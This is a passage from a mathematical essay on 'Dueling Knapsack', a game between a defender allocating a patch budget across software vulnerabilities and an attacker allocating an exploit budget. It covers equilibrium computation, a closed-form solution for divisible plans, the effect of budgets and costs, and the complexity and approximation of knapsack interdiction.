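The problem has only $n+1$ variables, but still a vast number of constraints. The ellipsoid method can solve it without listing them all. The method needs a separation procedure, which checks whether a proposed solution meets every constraint and, if not, returns a constraint that the solution violates.

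Solving the attacker's knapsack against $p$ checks the constraints on the exploit plans. If the best total exceeds $v$, the plan that achieves it gives a violated constraint. Testing whether $p$ lies in $\mathrm{conv}\,Y$ is harder because no list of inequalities is available. But by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver's equivalence of separation and optimization, an algorithm that finds the best plan in $Y$ for every choice of item values can also be used to test points against $\mathrm{conv}\,Y$, with at most polynomially more work. Being able to solve the defender's knapsack is therefore enough for this test.

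Ahmadinejad and colleagues state this reduction for every zero-sum game that has a bilinear form. They use it to give a polynomial-time algorithm for Colonel Blotto, with dynamic programming as the optimizer. Dynamic programming does the same job in Dueling Knapsack with whole-number costs, so finding the equilibrium takes time polynomial in $n$, the two budgets and the number of digits in the values. As with a single knapsack, this is practical when the budgets are small whole numbers. (Knapsack interdiction, in which the attacker sees the patches, is probably harder.)

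When the budgets are large numbers, an approximate equilibrium can still be computed. Xu cites work by Nicole Immorlica and colleagues showing that approximate replies lead to an approximate equilibrium if they are close enough to the best ones. Known algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best knapsack total in polynomial time. The resulting error is a percentage of the total value on the list, and that total may be much larger than the value of the game.

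### One linear program for small whole-number costs

The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. When costs are small whole numbers, using the dynamic programming table is more direct, because every patch plan corresponds to a path through it. The path starts at $(0,0)$, where the defender has considered no vulnerabilities and spent nothing. For each vulnerability $i$, it moves from $(i-1,b)$ to $(i,b)$ if the defender skips it, or to $(i,b+w_i^d)$ if the defender patches it and can afford to.

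A mixed plan then corresponds to one unit of flow spread over these paths. The coverage probability $p_i$ is the total flow on the steps that patch $i$. The flow conditions are linear because they only require the flow into a point to equal the flow out of it, so they describe $\mathrm{conv}\,Y$ exactly without a long list of inequalities.

The attacker's best reply fits into the same program. Let $V_{i,b}$ stand for the most that the attacker can still earn after considering the first $i$ vulnerabilities and spending $b$. The program minimises $V_{0,0}$ subject to the flow conditions and

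$$V_{i-1,b}\ge V_{i,b},\qquad V_{i-1,b}\ge \mu_i(1-p_i)+V_{i,\,b+w_i^a},\qquad V_{n,b}\ge 0,$$

where the middle condition applies only if $b+w_i^a\le W_a$. The result is a single linear program that gives the defender's equilibrium coverage. The lottery comes from the flow: follow any path that carries flow, give its plan the smallest amount found along it, subtract that amount, and repeat until no flow is left.

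With 1,000 vulnerabilities and budgets of 400 units on each side, the program has about 1.2 million variables, which is large but may still be solvable. The double oracle method would fill two tables of about 400,000 cells per round, which is easier if the number of rounds stays in the hundreds.

### Solvers for integer programming games

Researchers have also written general solvers for integer programming games, in which each player solves an optimization problem in whole numbers and the payoffs depend on everyone's choices. Dueling Knapsack is one of these games, but most published results concern general-sum games, which are harder for a reason unrelated to knapsacks. Carvalho and colleagues show that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so a fast general algorithm probably doesn't exist. The source of this difficulty is present even in two-player general-sum games with the full payoff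 table given, whereas a linear program can solve a zero-sum game from its full table.

Their sampled generation method follows the same steps as double oracle, but its small games are general-sum. It solves them by guessing which plans each player mixes and checking whether some probabilities over those plans form an equilibrium. They tested it on two-player knapsack games with up to 100 items, with values, costs and interaction terms drawn at random between −100 and 100. Within an hour per game, it solved nine out of ten games with 80 items and eight out of ten with 100. The solved games of these sizes needed at most eight plans per player, far fewer than the limit of $n$.

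The three unsolved games had only 14 to 16 plans per player when time ran out. The method was stuck guessing the mix in a tiny table, which a linear program could solve easily if the game were zero-sum. A second experiment supports this diagnosis. Carvalho and colleagues switched to correlated equilibria, which a linear program can find. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends a plan to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it. This change solved all 40 two-player games, the slowest in 8.5 seconds, and every solution also led to an ordinary equilibrium. The timeouts are therefore no reason to expect trouble with Dueling Knapsack at this size.

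Several newer solvers look only for pure equilibria, in which each player uses one definite plan. *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm* (Dragotto and Scatamacchia, 2021) searches for the pure equilibrium with the best total payoff, adding a constraint whenever a player would gain by deviating from the current candidate. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoffs, so there is no reason to select among them by total payoff.

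*Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) tested another pure-equilibrium method on knapsack games. With two players and indivisible items, the method solved 44 of 45 games with 20 items within an hour, 13 of 45 with 50 items and 1 of 45 with 80. It also solved 34% of 1,260 games in which players share a limited supply of each item. The method in *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints* (Hao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found an equilibrium in all 1,260 of those games, in 0.066 seconds on average. According to the paper, these games are unusually easy because the outcome with the highest total payoff is itself an equilibrium.

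The running example has no pure equilibrium, so this speed doesn't help with it. A correct solver of this kind would find none and give the defender no plan to follow. Duguet and colleagues note that their method can find mixed equilibria if it treats every plan as a separate option, but listing the plans may take exponential space.

A better match is cut-and-play, a method for finding mixed equilibria that Margarida Carvalho and others developed and that Duguet and colleagues summarize. It starts with a loose description of each player's convex hull, looks for an equilibrium of the loosened game, and adds constraints if no lottery can produce the result. For the defender in the example, it could start from the average budget. If the result were to always patch B and patch A half the time, the method would add the constraint $p_A+p_B\le 1$ to rule that out.

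## How costs and budgets shape both plans

The game becomes much simpler if each side can exploit or patch part of a vulnerability at a proportional cost. For example, a defender whose budget covers half the cost of patching A can patch half of A. For a wide range of budgets, the solution to this divisible game is a one-line formula. The formula shows how changing a cost, a value or a budget affects both plans, which is hard to see in the output of a linear program.

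When a vulnerability affects many machines, a fraction can literally mean a share of those machines. If the defender patches a random 55% of them and the attacker hits a random 60%, on average 27% are both hit and unpatched. For a vulnerability that can't be split this way, a fraction is a coverage probability, and each budget only has to hold on average.

### Deriving the formula

Here $a_i$ is the exploit cost and $d_i$ is the patch cost, which Goohs and colleagues write as $w_i^a$ and $w_i^d$. The attacker chooses fractions $q_i$ between 0 and 1 with $\sum a_i q_i\le W_a$, and the defender chooses fractions $p_i$ between 0 and 1 with $\sum d_i p_i\le W_d$. The payoff is $\sum \mu_i q_i(1-p_i)$.

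For fixed $p$, the attacker's best reply solves a linear program, and that program has a dual with the same optimal value. (The minimax theorem itself follows easily from this fact, as von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, points out.) The dual puts a price $\alpha$ on each unit of attack budget and allows each vulnerability a surplus $s_i$ above that price:

$$\min_{\alpha,\,s}\; \alpha W_a+\sum_i s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha a_i+s_i\ge \mu_i(1-p_i),\qquad \alpha,\,s_i\ge 0.$$

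The attacker's maximum is now a minimum, so the defender can choose $p$, $\alpha$ and $s$ together in a single linear program. Suppose that every surplus is zero. The defender then wants the lowest possible $\alpha$, and the constraints require $p_i\ge 1-\alpha a_i/\mu_i$. Patching exactly that much of everything costs $\sum d_i-\alpha S$, where

$$S=\sum_i \frac{a_i d_i}{\mu_i}.$$

Setting this cost equal to $W_d$ gives $\alpha$, and the loss is $\alpha W_a$:

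$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i d_i-W_d}{S},\qquad p_i=1-\frac{\alpha a_i}{\mu_i},\qquad V=\frac{W_a\left(\sum_i d_i-W_d\right)}{S}.$$

The defender can hold the loss to $V$, and no patch plan can guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose the attacker chooses $q_i=\nu d_i/\mu_i$ with $\nu=W_a/S$, which uses exactly the attack budget. Without patches, the attacker gains $\sum\mu_i q_i=\nu\sum d_i$. Each unit of patch budget reduces this gain by $\mu_i q_i/d_i=\nu$, whichever vulnerability the defender spends it on, so patching can reduce it by at most $\nu W_d$. The attacker therefore gains at least $\nu(\sum d_i-W_d)=V$.

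The argument works as long as every fraction lies between 0 and 1. That requires three things:

- The patch budget is at most $\sum d_i$. (With more, the defender patches everything and loses nothing.)
- $\alpha\le\mu_i/a_i$ for every vulnerability, or some $p_i$ would be negative.
- $\nu\le\mu_i/d_i$ for every vulnerability, or some $q_i$ would exceed 1.

Special cases of the formula have already been published. Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, studied an attacker who hits $k_a$ of $m$ targets while a defender protects $k_d$ of them. When no probability reaches a limit, the game's value is $k_a(m-k_d)/\sum(1/\mu_i)$, which is the formula above with every cost set to 1. Xu and Lui (2022), in *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, found probabilities of the same form for a linear game in which both sides also pay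 for the resources they use. Neither result allows costs to differ between targets. Deriving the version with different costs takes only a few lines, so it may well have been published elsewhere.

The formula is also exact for whole vulnerabilities when costs are equal. Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, prove that when every resource unit costs the same and the budget is a whole number of units, a lottery over whole plans can produce any fractional allocation that fits the budget. The previous section's problem of coverage that no lottery can produce comes from unequal costs and from budgets that leave a remainder.

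### Why the example gives 6 and not 5.24

In the running example the patch costs add up to 4, and $S=0.6+0.33+0.4=\tfrac43$. This gives $\alpha=1.5$, $\nu=3$ and a value of 6.

| Vulnerability | $a_i d_i/\mu_i$ | Patch probability | Exploit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.6 |

The patches cost 1.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2 and the exploits cost 1.8 + 1 + 1.2 = 4, so both sides spend their whole budgets.

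With indivisible vulnerabilities the value was 5.24. Fractions help both sides, but here they help the attacker more. After exploiting A, the attacker has one unit left, which now covers half of B or C, while the defender's two useful plans already use the whole budget. The bounds in the previous section reflect this difference, at 6.29 with fractions for the attacker alone and 5 with fractions for the defender alone.

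Allowing partial patches can also help the defender. Suppose there is only one vulnerability, worth 1, which costs 1 to exploit and 2 to patch, and each side has a budget of 1. A defender who must patch all or nothing can't patch it and loses 1. A defender who can patch a fraction of it patches half and loses 0.5.

The two values never differ by more than the largest single value on the list. A fractional knapsack has a best solution with at most one fractional item, so each side loses at most the value of one vulnerability by rounding to whole items. *A simple (2 + ε)-approximation for knapsack interdiction* (Weninger, 2026) uses the same rounding argument for the game in which the attacker sees the patches. In the example the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful. For a list of 1,000 vulnerabilities of similar value, with hundreds exploited and unpatched on average, the error is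 under 1%.

### Each side follows the other side's costs

The patch probability $1-\alpha a_i/\mu_i$ depends on $a_i$, the cost of *exploiting* vulnerability $i$. The defender's own cost of patching $i$ affects this probability only through $\alpha$, which is the same for every vulnerability. The defender therefore patches a vulnerability less often if it is costly to exploit, and more often if it gives the attacker a high return per unit of exploit cost. In the example, the attacker earns 3.33 per unit of exploit cost from A, 3 from B and 2.5 from C, so the defender patches A most often and C least often.

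Against an attacker who reacts, the defender ranks A first even though its patch costs twice as much as B's. If the defender patched A less because of that cost, the attacker would shift budget to A. The usual advice is to rank vulnerabilities by value per unit of *patch* cost, which puts B first but assumes that the attacker never reacts.

Likewise, the attacker's probability $\nu d_i/\mu_i$ depends on its own exploit costs only through $\nu$, and the attacker favors vulnerabilities that are expensive to patch. If A's patch cost rises from 2 to 3, the attacker's probability of exploiting A rises from 0.6 to 0.73, and it exploits B and C less often. The defender's chance of leaving a vulnerability unpatched rises by the same 22% for all three.

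Other things equal, the attacker also exploits a more valuable vulnerability less often. If C's value rises from 5 to 6, its exploit probability falls from 0.6 to 0.53, because the defender now patches it with probability 0.47, up from 0.4. Patching C is still worthwhile for the defender at the lower exploit probability, since each exploit does more damage. Xu and Lui describe the same pattern, in which the defender favours the more valuable targets and the attacker puts more into those that the defender protects less effectively.

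These rules are exact only in the divisible game. In the indivisible solution, the defender patches A with probability 0.48 and B and C with probability 0.52, so B is patched more often than A, the reverse of their order in the divisible game. With three vulnerabilities, which ones fit together in a budget can matter more than any ratio.

### What an extra unit of budget is worth

Xu and Lui call $\alpha$ and $\nu$ shadow prices. One more unit of attack budget gains the attacker $\alpha=1.5$, so an attack budget of 5 raises the value from 6 to 7.5. One more unit of patch budget saves the defender $\nu=3$, so a patch budget of 3 lowers the value from 6 to 3. Each rate stays constant as that side's budget changes, provided the formula's conditions hold, which in the example means patch budgets from ⅔ to 4 and attack budgets up to 6⅔.

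The two budgets may be in different units, such as staff hours and dollars, so percentage changes are a better comparison than the per-unit effects, which make patching look twice as effective as attacking here. A 1% larger attack budget always raises the value by 1%. A 1% larger patch budget lowers it by $W_d/(\sum d_i-W_d)$ percent, which is also 1% in the example because the defender can afford exactly half of the patches. The same increase would lower the value by 9% for a defender who can afford 90% of the patches, but by only a third of a percent for one who can afford a quarter.

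The numbers change when vulnerabilities are indivisible. With a patch budget of 3, the defender can then patch A and B together, and the value falls by 1.90, from 5.24 to 3.33. With an attack budget of 5, the attacker can exploit A and B together, and the value rises by 2.10, to 7.33. An extra unit of budget can change the value a lot if it makes a new combination possible, or have no effect if it doesn't.

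The patch probabilities in the formula don't contain $W_a$, which helps a defender who can't estimate the attack budget. A richer attacker causes a proportionally larger loss, but the defender's best response is to keep patching in the same proportions. Likewise, the exploit probabilities don't contain $W_d$. With indivisible vulnerabilities, this independence is approximate at best. When the attack budget rises from 4 to 5 in the example, the defender's probability of patching A rises from 10/21 to 2/3.

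The same prices show which estimates need the most care. The table gives the rate at which the game's value changes with a small increase in each input.

| Vulnerability | Per unit of value | Per unit of exploit cost | Per unit of patch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.27 | −0.90 | +1.65 |
| B | +0.25 | −0.75 | +1.50 |
| C | +0.36 | −0.90 | +1.20 |

The first column is $q_i(1-p_i)$, the chance that the attacker exploits the vulnerability while it is unpatched. The second is $-\alpha q_i$ and the third is $\nu p_i$. Both come from multiplying the extra amount a side expects to spend by what its budget is worth. A mistake about C's value therefore does more harm than the same mistake about A's, even though A is worth twice as much.

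### Cheaper exploits

Exploit costs appear to be falling quickly, and the effect depends on whether they all fall by the same proportion. If every exploit becomes 20% cheaper, the attacker can buy what a budget of 5 would have bought at the old costs. If only C's exploit cost falls, from 2 to 1, both sides change how they divide their spending.

| | Original costs | All exploits 20% cheaper | C's exploit cost halved |
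|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Patch B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Patch C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Exploit A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Exploit B | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.59 |
| Exploit C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Value of the game | 6 | 7.5 | 7.06 |

After the uniform fall, the loss is a quarter higher, and the defender can't reduce it by reallocating the same budget. It would have to increase its budget from 2 units to 2.4 to bring the loss back to 6.

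When only C's exploit gets cheaper, the defender moves patches from A and B to C. The attacker raises all three exploit probabilities by the same 18% rather than concentrating on C. Spending on C drops from 1.2 to 0.71, and the savings go to A and B. So a defender who learns that one exploit has become cheap should patch that vulnerability more, but should also expect more attacks on the others.

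### When a probability reaches 0 or 1

If all exploit costs halve, the effect is the same as raising the attack budget to 8 at the old costs. All three exploits together cost only 7 at those costs, so the attacker exploits everything and has budget to spare. The defender is back to an ordinary knapsack in the original values, patches B and half of A, and saves 11 of the 21 at stake. The value of the game is therefore 10, which it already reaches at an attack budget of 6⅔. The formula doesn't apply at a budget of 8, where it would give a value of 12 and an impossible probability of 1.2 for exploiting A and C.

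When both budgets are scarce, the prices $\alpha$ and $\nu$ sort the vulnerabilities into three groups:

- **Ignored:** $\mu_i/a_i<\alpha$. Even unpatched, the vulnerability earns less per unit than the attacker can get elsewhere. The attacker never exploits it and the defender never patches it.
- **Conceded:** $\mu_i/a_i>\alpha$ but $\mu_i/d_i<\nu$. It is well worth exploiting and too dear to patch, so the attacker always exploits it and the defender never patches it.
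- **Contested:** both ratios are above the prices, and both sides randomize as before.

No vulnerability is patched for certain in this case, since the attacker would then avoid it and the patch would be wasted. With $G$ for the conceded group, $K$ for the contested group and $S_K$ for the sum $S$ taken over $K$ alone, the solution is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_K d_i-W_d}{S_K},\qquad \nu=\frac{W_a-\sum_G a_i}{S_K},\qquad V=\sum_G\mu_i+\alpha\Bigl(W_a-\sum_G a_i\Bigr).$$

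For instance, suppose the example also includes a vulnerability D, with value 1, exploit cost 2 and patch cost 1. Applying the original formula to all four vulnerabilities gives a game value of 3.6 and a patch probability of −0.8 for D. The 3.6 can't be right, because adding a vulnerability never hurts the attacker. Exploiting D gains the attacker at most 0.5 per unit of budget, well below 1.5, so both sides ignore it and the game value stays at 6.

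Suppose D is replaced with a vulnerability E that has value 4, exploit cost 1 and patch cost 4. Exploiting E earns 4 per unit, while patching it saves at most 1. The attacker always exploits E and has 3 units left for A, B and C, so the value of the game is 4 + 3 × 1.5 = 8.5. The defender patches A, B and C as before, but the attacker exploits each of them a quarter less often.

A vulnerability can also sit exactly on the border between two groups. In *Additive Security Games*, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) worked through these cases for targets with equal costs, sorting the targets by whether their probabilities of being attacked and defended are each 0, 1 or in between. If no two targets have the same value, at most one is attacked only some of the time and never defended, and at most one is always attacked and defended only some of the time. Their algorithm tries the possible group sizes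 and checks each candidate solution.

When costs are unequal, it's easier to solve the defender's linear program with standard software. The program has one $p_i$ and one $s_i$ for each vulnerability plus a single $\alpha$, so a list of 1,000 vulnerabilities needs only 2,001 variables. The defender can also solve it by searching over $\alpha$. For a fixed $\alpha$, the defender goes down the list in order of value per unit of patch cost and patches each vulnerability up to $1-\alpha a_i/\mu_i$ until the budget runs out. The resulting loss bound is a convex function of $\alpha$, so the defender can find its minimum by repeatedly narrowing the range of $\alpha$.

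The groups depend on the rules of the game. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) extends FlipIt to many machines and limits each side's activity. In its equilibria, the attacker always attacks an undefended machine. No machine is ignored, because the attacker uses up budget only in retaking machines, and keeping one that the defender never recovers takes almost none. In Bahamondes and Dahan's game, inspections can fail, so the hider may fill a location to capacity even when the seeker is certain to inspect it. One would expect the same with patches that often don't work.

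Work on continuous bilevel knapsacks uses the same price $\alpha$ for a game that looks almost identical. Both sides can also take fractions of items in that game, but the attacker sees the patches first and can take only the unpatched part of each item. Weninger describes an algorithm that solves a fractional knapsack problem for each of about $n$ candidate prices. In *Approximation Algorithms for Interdiction Problem with Packing Constraints*, Chen, Wu and Zhang (2022) credit the first fast algorithm to Margarida Carvalho and others, and a faster one to Dennis Fischer and Gerhard Woeginger.

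The divisible and bilevel games differ in how much it costs to exploit a half-patched vulnerability. In the divisible game, the attacker spends the full exploit cost and gets half the value on average. In the bilevel game, the attacker spends only half the cost, for the half that is still open, so a partial patch doesn't waste any of the attacker's budget. With the costs and budgets of the running example, the value of the game is 10 in the bilevel version and 6 in the divisible version.

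## Planning when the attacker can see the patches

Dueling Knapsack assumes that the attacker chooses exploits without knowing which patches are in place. Often that is too optimistic. Many servers reveal their software's version number to anyone who connects, and an attacker can sometimes send a harmless request that gets a different answer once a patch is installed. If the attacker can check every vulnerability this way, the game becomes knapsack interdiction. The defender commits to a patch plan, the attacker sees it, and then the attacker fills the attack budget with the best exploits that still work. With $x$ for the exploit plan and $y$ for the patch plan, the defender's problem is

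$$\min_{y\in Y}\ \max_{x\in X}\ \sum_i \mu_i\,x_i\,(1-y_i).$$

The payoff is the same as before. Only the order of moves has changed.

In the running example, the defender loses 11 if it patches A and 10 if it patches B, C or both, so the least it can lose is 10.

| Who sees what | Defender's loss |
|---|---|
| The defender sees the exploits before patching | 0 |
| Neither side sees the other's plan | 5.24 |
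| The attacker sees the patches before exploiting | 10 |

The loss in the first row is 0 because the defender has enough budget to patch whatever the attacker has chosen. The three numbers can be equal in other games, but their order never reverses, because a player who sees the other side's move before choosing can always ignore it.

### Public probabilities, hidden draw

The minimax theorem implies that the defender can publish the probabilities in its mixed plan without doing any worse, as long as it hides which plan it draws. In the running example, the defender's best mix is to patch {A} with probability 10/21 and {B,C} otherwise.

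If the attacker sees which patches were drawn, it earns 11 when the defender has patched A and 10 when the defender has patched B and C, for an average of 10.48. Always patching B and C would hold the attacker to 10, so the defender gains nothing by randomizing against an attacker who always sees the result.

Suppose instead that the attacker sees the draw with probability $\lambda$. If the defender patches {A} with probability $d$ and {B,C} otherwise, its expected loss is

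$$\lambda\,(10+d)+(1-\lambda)\max\{11d,\;10(1-d)\}.$$

When $d$ is below $\tfrac{10}{21}$, increasing it slightly raises the expected loss by $\lambda$ per unit through the cases where the attacker sees the draw, and lowers it by $10(1-\lambda)$ per unit through the cases where the attacker doesn't. The original mix therefore remains the best one until $\lambda$ reaches 10/11, and the expected loss up to that point is $5.24\,(1+\lambda)$. In this example, the defender should keep randomizing unless the attacker sees the patches more than about 91% of the time.

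A partial leak can hurt the defender as much as a complete one. The defender here patches B and C together or not at all, so an attacker who checks only B learns the whole plan.

### How much hiding can be worth

Hiding the draw cuts the loss almost in half in the example. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, bounded this gain in a related game. One player removes $\Gamma$ links from a network, and the other, the flow player, sends as much material as possible from a source to a destination. The flow player sees which links are gone before choosing routes in the standard version, but knows only the probabilities in the randomized version. The flow in the standard version is at most $\Gamma+1$ times the expected flow in the randomized version, and no smaller factor works for every network.

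Their example for the second claim can be pictured as a hundred small pipes, each carrying one unit, that lead into a junction, and five pipes of unlimited size that lead out of it. The interdictor can remove four pipes. If the flow player sees which pipes are gone before choosing routes, the interdictor does best to remove four small ones, which leaves a flow of 96. Removing four large pipes would achieve nothing, because everything could go through the fifth. If the flow player has to choose routes in advance, the interdictor can remove four of the five large pipes at random. Each large pipe then survives with probability 1/5, so the expected flow is 20 however the flow player divides the 100 units among them.

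The same bound holds for patching, with $\Gamma$ replaced by $k$, the largest number of patches in any plan that fits the patch budget. The proof takes the best hidden mix and finds a single plan in it that is good enough to use openly:

1. Let $p_i$ be the coverage probabilities of the best hidden mix, and let $H$ be the set of vulnerabilities with $p_i>k/(k+1)$. The coverage probabilities add up to at most $k$, so $H$ has at most $k$ members.
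2. The mix leaves each member of $H$ unpatched with probability below $1/(k+1)$. The chance that it leaves any of them unpatched is therefore below 1, so at least one plan in the mix patches all of $H$.
3. Suppose the defender uses that plan openly. Every vulnerability it leaves open has $1-p_i\ge 1/(k+1)$. Whatever the attacker now earns, the same exploits would have earned at least $1/(k+1)$ of that against the hidden mix.

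The visible loss is therefore at most $k+1$ times the hidden one. In the running example, the limit is 3 and the actual ratio is 1.91. The ratio reaches its limit when there are ten vulnerabilities of equal value and cost, with a budget for nine patches and one exploit. An attacker who can see the patches always finds the open vulnerability, while one who can't finds it one time in ten, so the ratio is 10.

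Hiding the patches can also gain the defender nothing. With an attack budget of 7 in the running example, the attacker exploits all three vulnerabilities and the defender loses 10, whether or not the attacker can see the patches.

Bertsimas and colleagues also show that randomizing helps the interdictor as much as seeing the flow player's routes in advance would. This holds because the flow player can split the flow among many routes, so a single definite plan can do whatever a mixture of plans does. An attacker who must exploit each vulnerability completely or not at all has to randomize to get the same effect. In patching, therefore, randomizing helps the defender as much as seeing the attacker's probabilities in advance, but less than seeing the exploits themselves. Randomizing brings the loss down only to 5.24, while seeing the exploits brings it down to 0.

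### A level above NP

The yes-or-no version of the ordinary knapsack problem is in NP, because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of items fits the budget and is worth at least $K$. In knapsack interdiction, the question is whether some patch plan within the defender's budget ensures that *every* exploit plan within the attacker's budget earns less than $K$. A proposed patch plan is harder to check, because doing so means solving the attacker's knapsack problem, which is itself NP-hard.

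The class $\Sigma_2^p$ consists of questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a quick check succeeds?" It is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with NP and adds one more "there is" or "for every" at each level. A problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Study on the Computational Complexity of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem* that knapsack interdiction is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

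Planners often write an NP-hard problem as an integer program and solve it with standard software, which works well for many such problems. But Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Bilevel Knapsack with Interdiction Constraints*, point out that knapsack interdiction has no integer program of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that its levels above some point contain no new problems. They compare how surprising a collapse would be to a proof that P = NP.

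The planner's problem stays hard even when the costs are small whole numbers. Dynamic programming can then solve the attacker's knapsack quickly, which makes each patch plan easy to check and brings the problem down into NP. But Caprara and colleagues showed in 2014 that it is still NP-complete when all the numbers are written in unary, where the number 7 takes seven marks. Dynamic programming solves a single knapsack in time polynomial in $n$ and the budgets, and the methods described earlier do the same for the hidden game, but no algorithm can do so for this problem unless P = NP.

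A defender who can hide the draw gets both a smaller loss and an easier problem, even though a mixed plan is more complicated than a single plan. Coverage probabilities can change gradually, so a linear program can find the best ones. A defender whose patches are visible has to choose one definite plan. Dynamic programming doesn't help with that choice because each plan leaves the attacker with a different list of exploits, and there can be up to $2^n$ such lists. Dynamic programming does help in a variant that Caprara and colleagues compare, where the first player changes only the second player's budget. One knapsack table covers every case in that variant because it already contains the answers for all smaller budgets.

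(Hiding doesn't make every interdiction problem easy. Bertsimas and colleagues show that the randomized network game is still NP-hard when $\Gamma$ can be any number.)

Making all patches cost the same doesn't make the problem easy either. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, prove that knapsack interdiction remains $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when every patch costs 1. An ordinary knapsack problem, by contrast, becomes trivial when all items cost the same, because the chooser just takes the most valuable ones. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which the defender's patches fix the truth values of some variables, the attacker's exploits fix the rest, and the attacker reaches the target value only if every clause of a formula is true. Each exploit cost is a long number with separate digits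 for the variables and clauses. Even the paper's small illustration, with four variables and three clauses, needs nine-digit costs. No real list of vulnerabilities would look like that, so the result doesn't rule out methods that work well on ordinary lists.

### A fast approximation

Weninger gives such a method, which guarantees a loss of at most $2+\varepsilon$ times the best possible, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the planner chooses. The method replaces the attacker's difficult problem with an easier one whose optimal value is never more than twice as large.

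1. **Relax the attacker's problem.** Remove any vulnerability whose exploit costs more than the whole attack budget. Then suppose that the attacker can buy part of an exploit for part of its cost and value. This never lowers the attacker's gain, and it at most doubles it, by the same argument that showed the repaired greedy method secures at least half of the best total.
2. **Price the attack budget.** As in the divisible game, charge the attacker $\alpha$ per unit of budget. An unpatched vulnerability is then worth a surplus of $\max(0,\mu_i-\alpha a_i)$, where $a_i$ is its exploit cost. For any price $\alpha\ge 0$, the relaxed attacker gains at most $\alpha W_a$ plus the surpluses of all unpatched vulnerabilities.
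3. **Solve one knapsack per candidate price.** With the price fixed, the defender wants to remove as much surplus as the patch budget allows. This is an ordinary knapsack problem. The only prices worth trying are 0 and the ratios $\mu_i/a_i$, because between two neighbouring candidates the bound for any patch plan changes along a straight line and so is lowest at one end.
4. **Keep the patch plan with the lowest bound.**

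In the running example, the candidate prices are 0, 2.5, 3 and 3.33. The surpluses and best patches in the table don't depend on the attack budget, so the last two columns show the bound for both the usual budget of 4 and a budget of 3.

| Price | Surplus of A, B, C | Best patches | Surplus left | Bound, attack budget 4 | Bound, attack budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6, 5 | {B,C} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
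| 2.5 | 2.5, 1, 0 | {A} | 1 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | {A} | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 3.33 | 0, 0, 0 | any | 0 | 13.33 | 10 |

With an attack budget of 4, the lowest bound is 10, at a price of 0, and the method patches B and C. This is the true optimum. The price is 0 because the attacker can exploit everything left unpatched with one unit of budget to spare, so more budget would not help.

With an attack budget of 3, the method patches A because that gives the lowest bound, 8.5. The bound assumes the attacker exploits B and half of C. A real attacker can't buy half an exploit and gets only 6, from B. The bound therefore overstates the loss, but patching A is again the best plan.

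The steps so far guarantee a factor of 2, but the knapsacks in step 3 can still be slow to solve when the numbers are large. To speed them up, Weninger guesses the loss, rounds the surpluses in proportion to the guess, and uses binary search to correct it. The running time then grows roughly as $n^3/\varepsilon$. Rounding in proportion to the most valuable item, as is usual for an ordinary knapsack, would be too coarse because the defender may patch the most valuable items and leave a much smaller loss.

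Weninger uses three vulnerabilities, arranged much like the running example, to show that the factor of 2 can't be improved without changing the method. The attack budget is $2M$ and the patch budget is 2, where $M$ is a whole number of at least 3.

| Vulnerability | Value | Exploit cost | Patch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2M-1$ | $2M$ | 2 |
| 2 | $M+1$ | $M+1$ | 1 |
| 3 | $M+1$ | $M+1$ | 1 |

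If the defender patches vulnerability 1, the attacker has the budget to exploit only one of the other two and earns $M+1$. But the relaxed attacker spends the rest of the budget on part of the other exploit and earns $2M$. The method therefore selects patches for vulnerabilities 2 and 3, and the defender loses $2M-1$. With $M=100$, the defender loses 199 instead of 101.

Such cases were rare in Weninger's tests, which used 1,274 standard problems with 10 to 500 items. With $\varepsilon=1$, the method's plan was optimal for 68% of them and on average within 0.4% of the optimum. The worst plan lost 1.5 times as much as the optimal plan, and the ratio exceeded 1.2 on at most ten problems. The method took 2.5 milliseconds on average and was about 22 times as fast as a leading exact solver, even though the solver could use 16 processor threads and the method used one. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to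 0.1 raised the share of optimal plans to 89%, but the method was then only 6.5 times as fast as the solver.

The test problems mostly use random numbers rather than data on real vulnerabilities, and real lists can be longer. The slowest test at $\varepsilon=1$ took 74 milliseconds. If the time grows with the cube of the list's length, the same test with 1,400 vulnerabilities would take under two seconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but estimating the attacker's costs is much harder.

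Chen and colleagues had already found a method with a stronger guarantee, one that gets within any chosen percentage of the best loss in polynomial time. A planner can try every choice the defender might make among the most valuable vulnerabilities, but can't fix the attacker's reply in advance. Chen and colleagues show that only a limited number of replies matter, which lets them turn the rest of the problem into a linear program. The method is mainly of theoretical interest because, by Weninger's analysis, its running time is $n$ raised to a power that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore multiplies the exponent by about 16.

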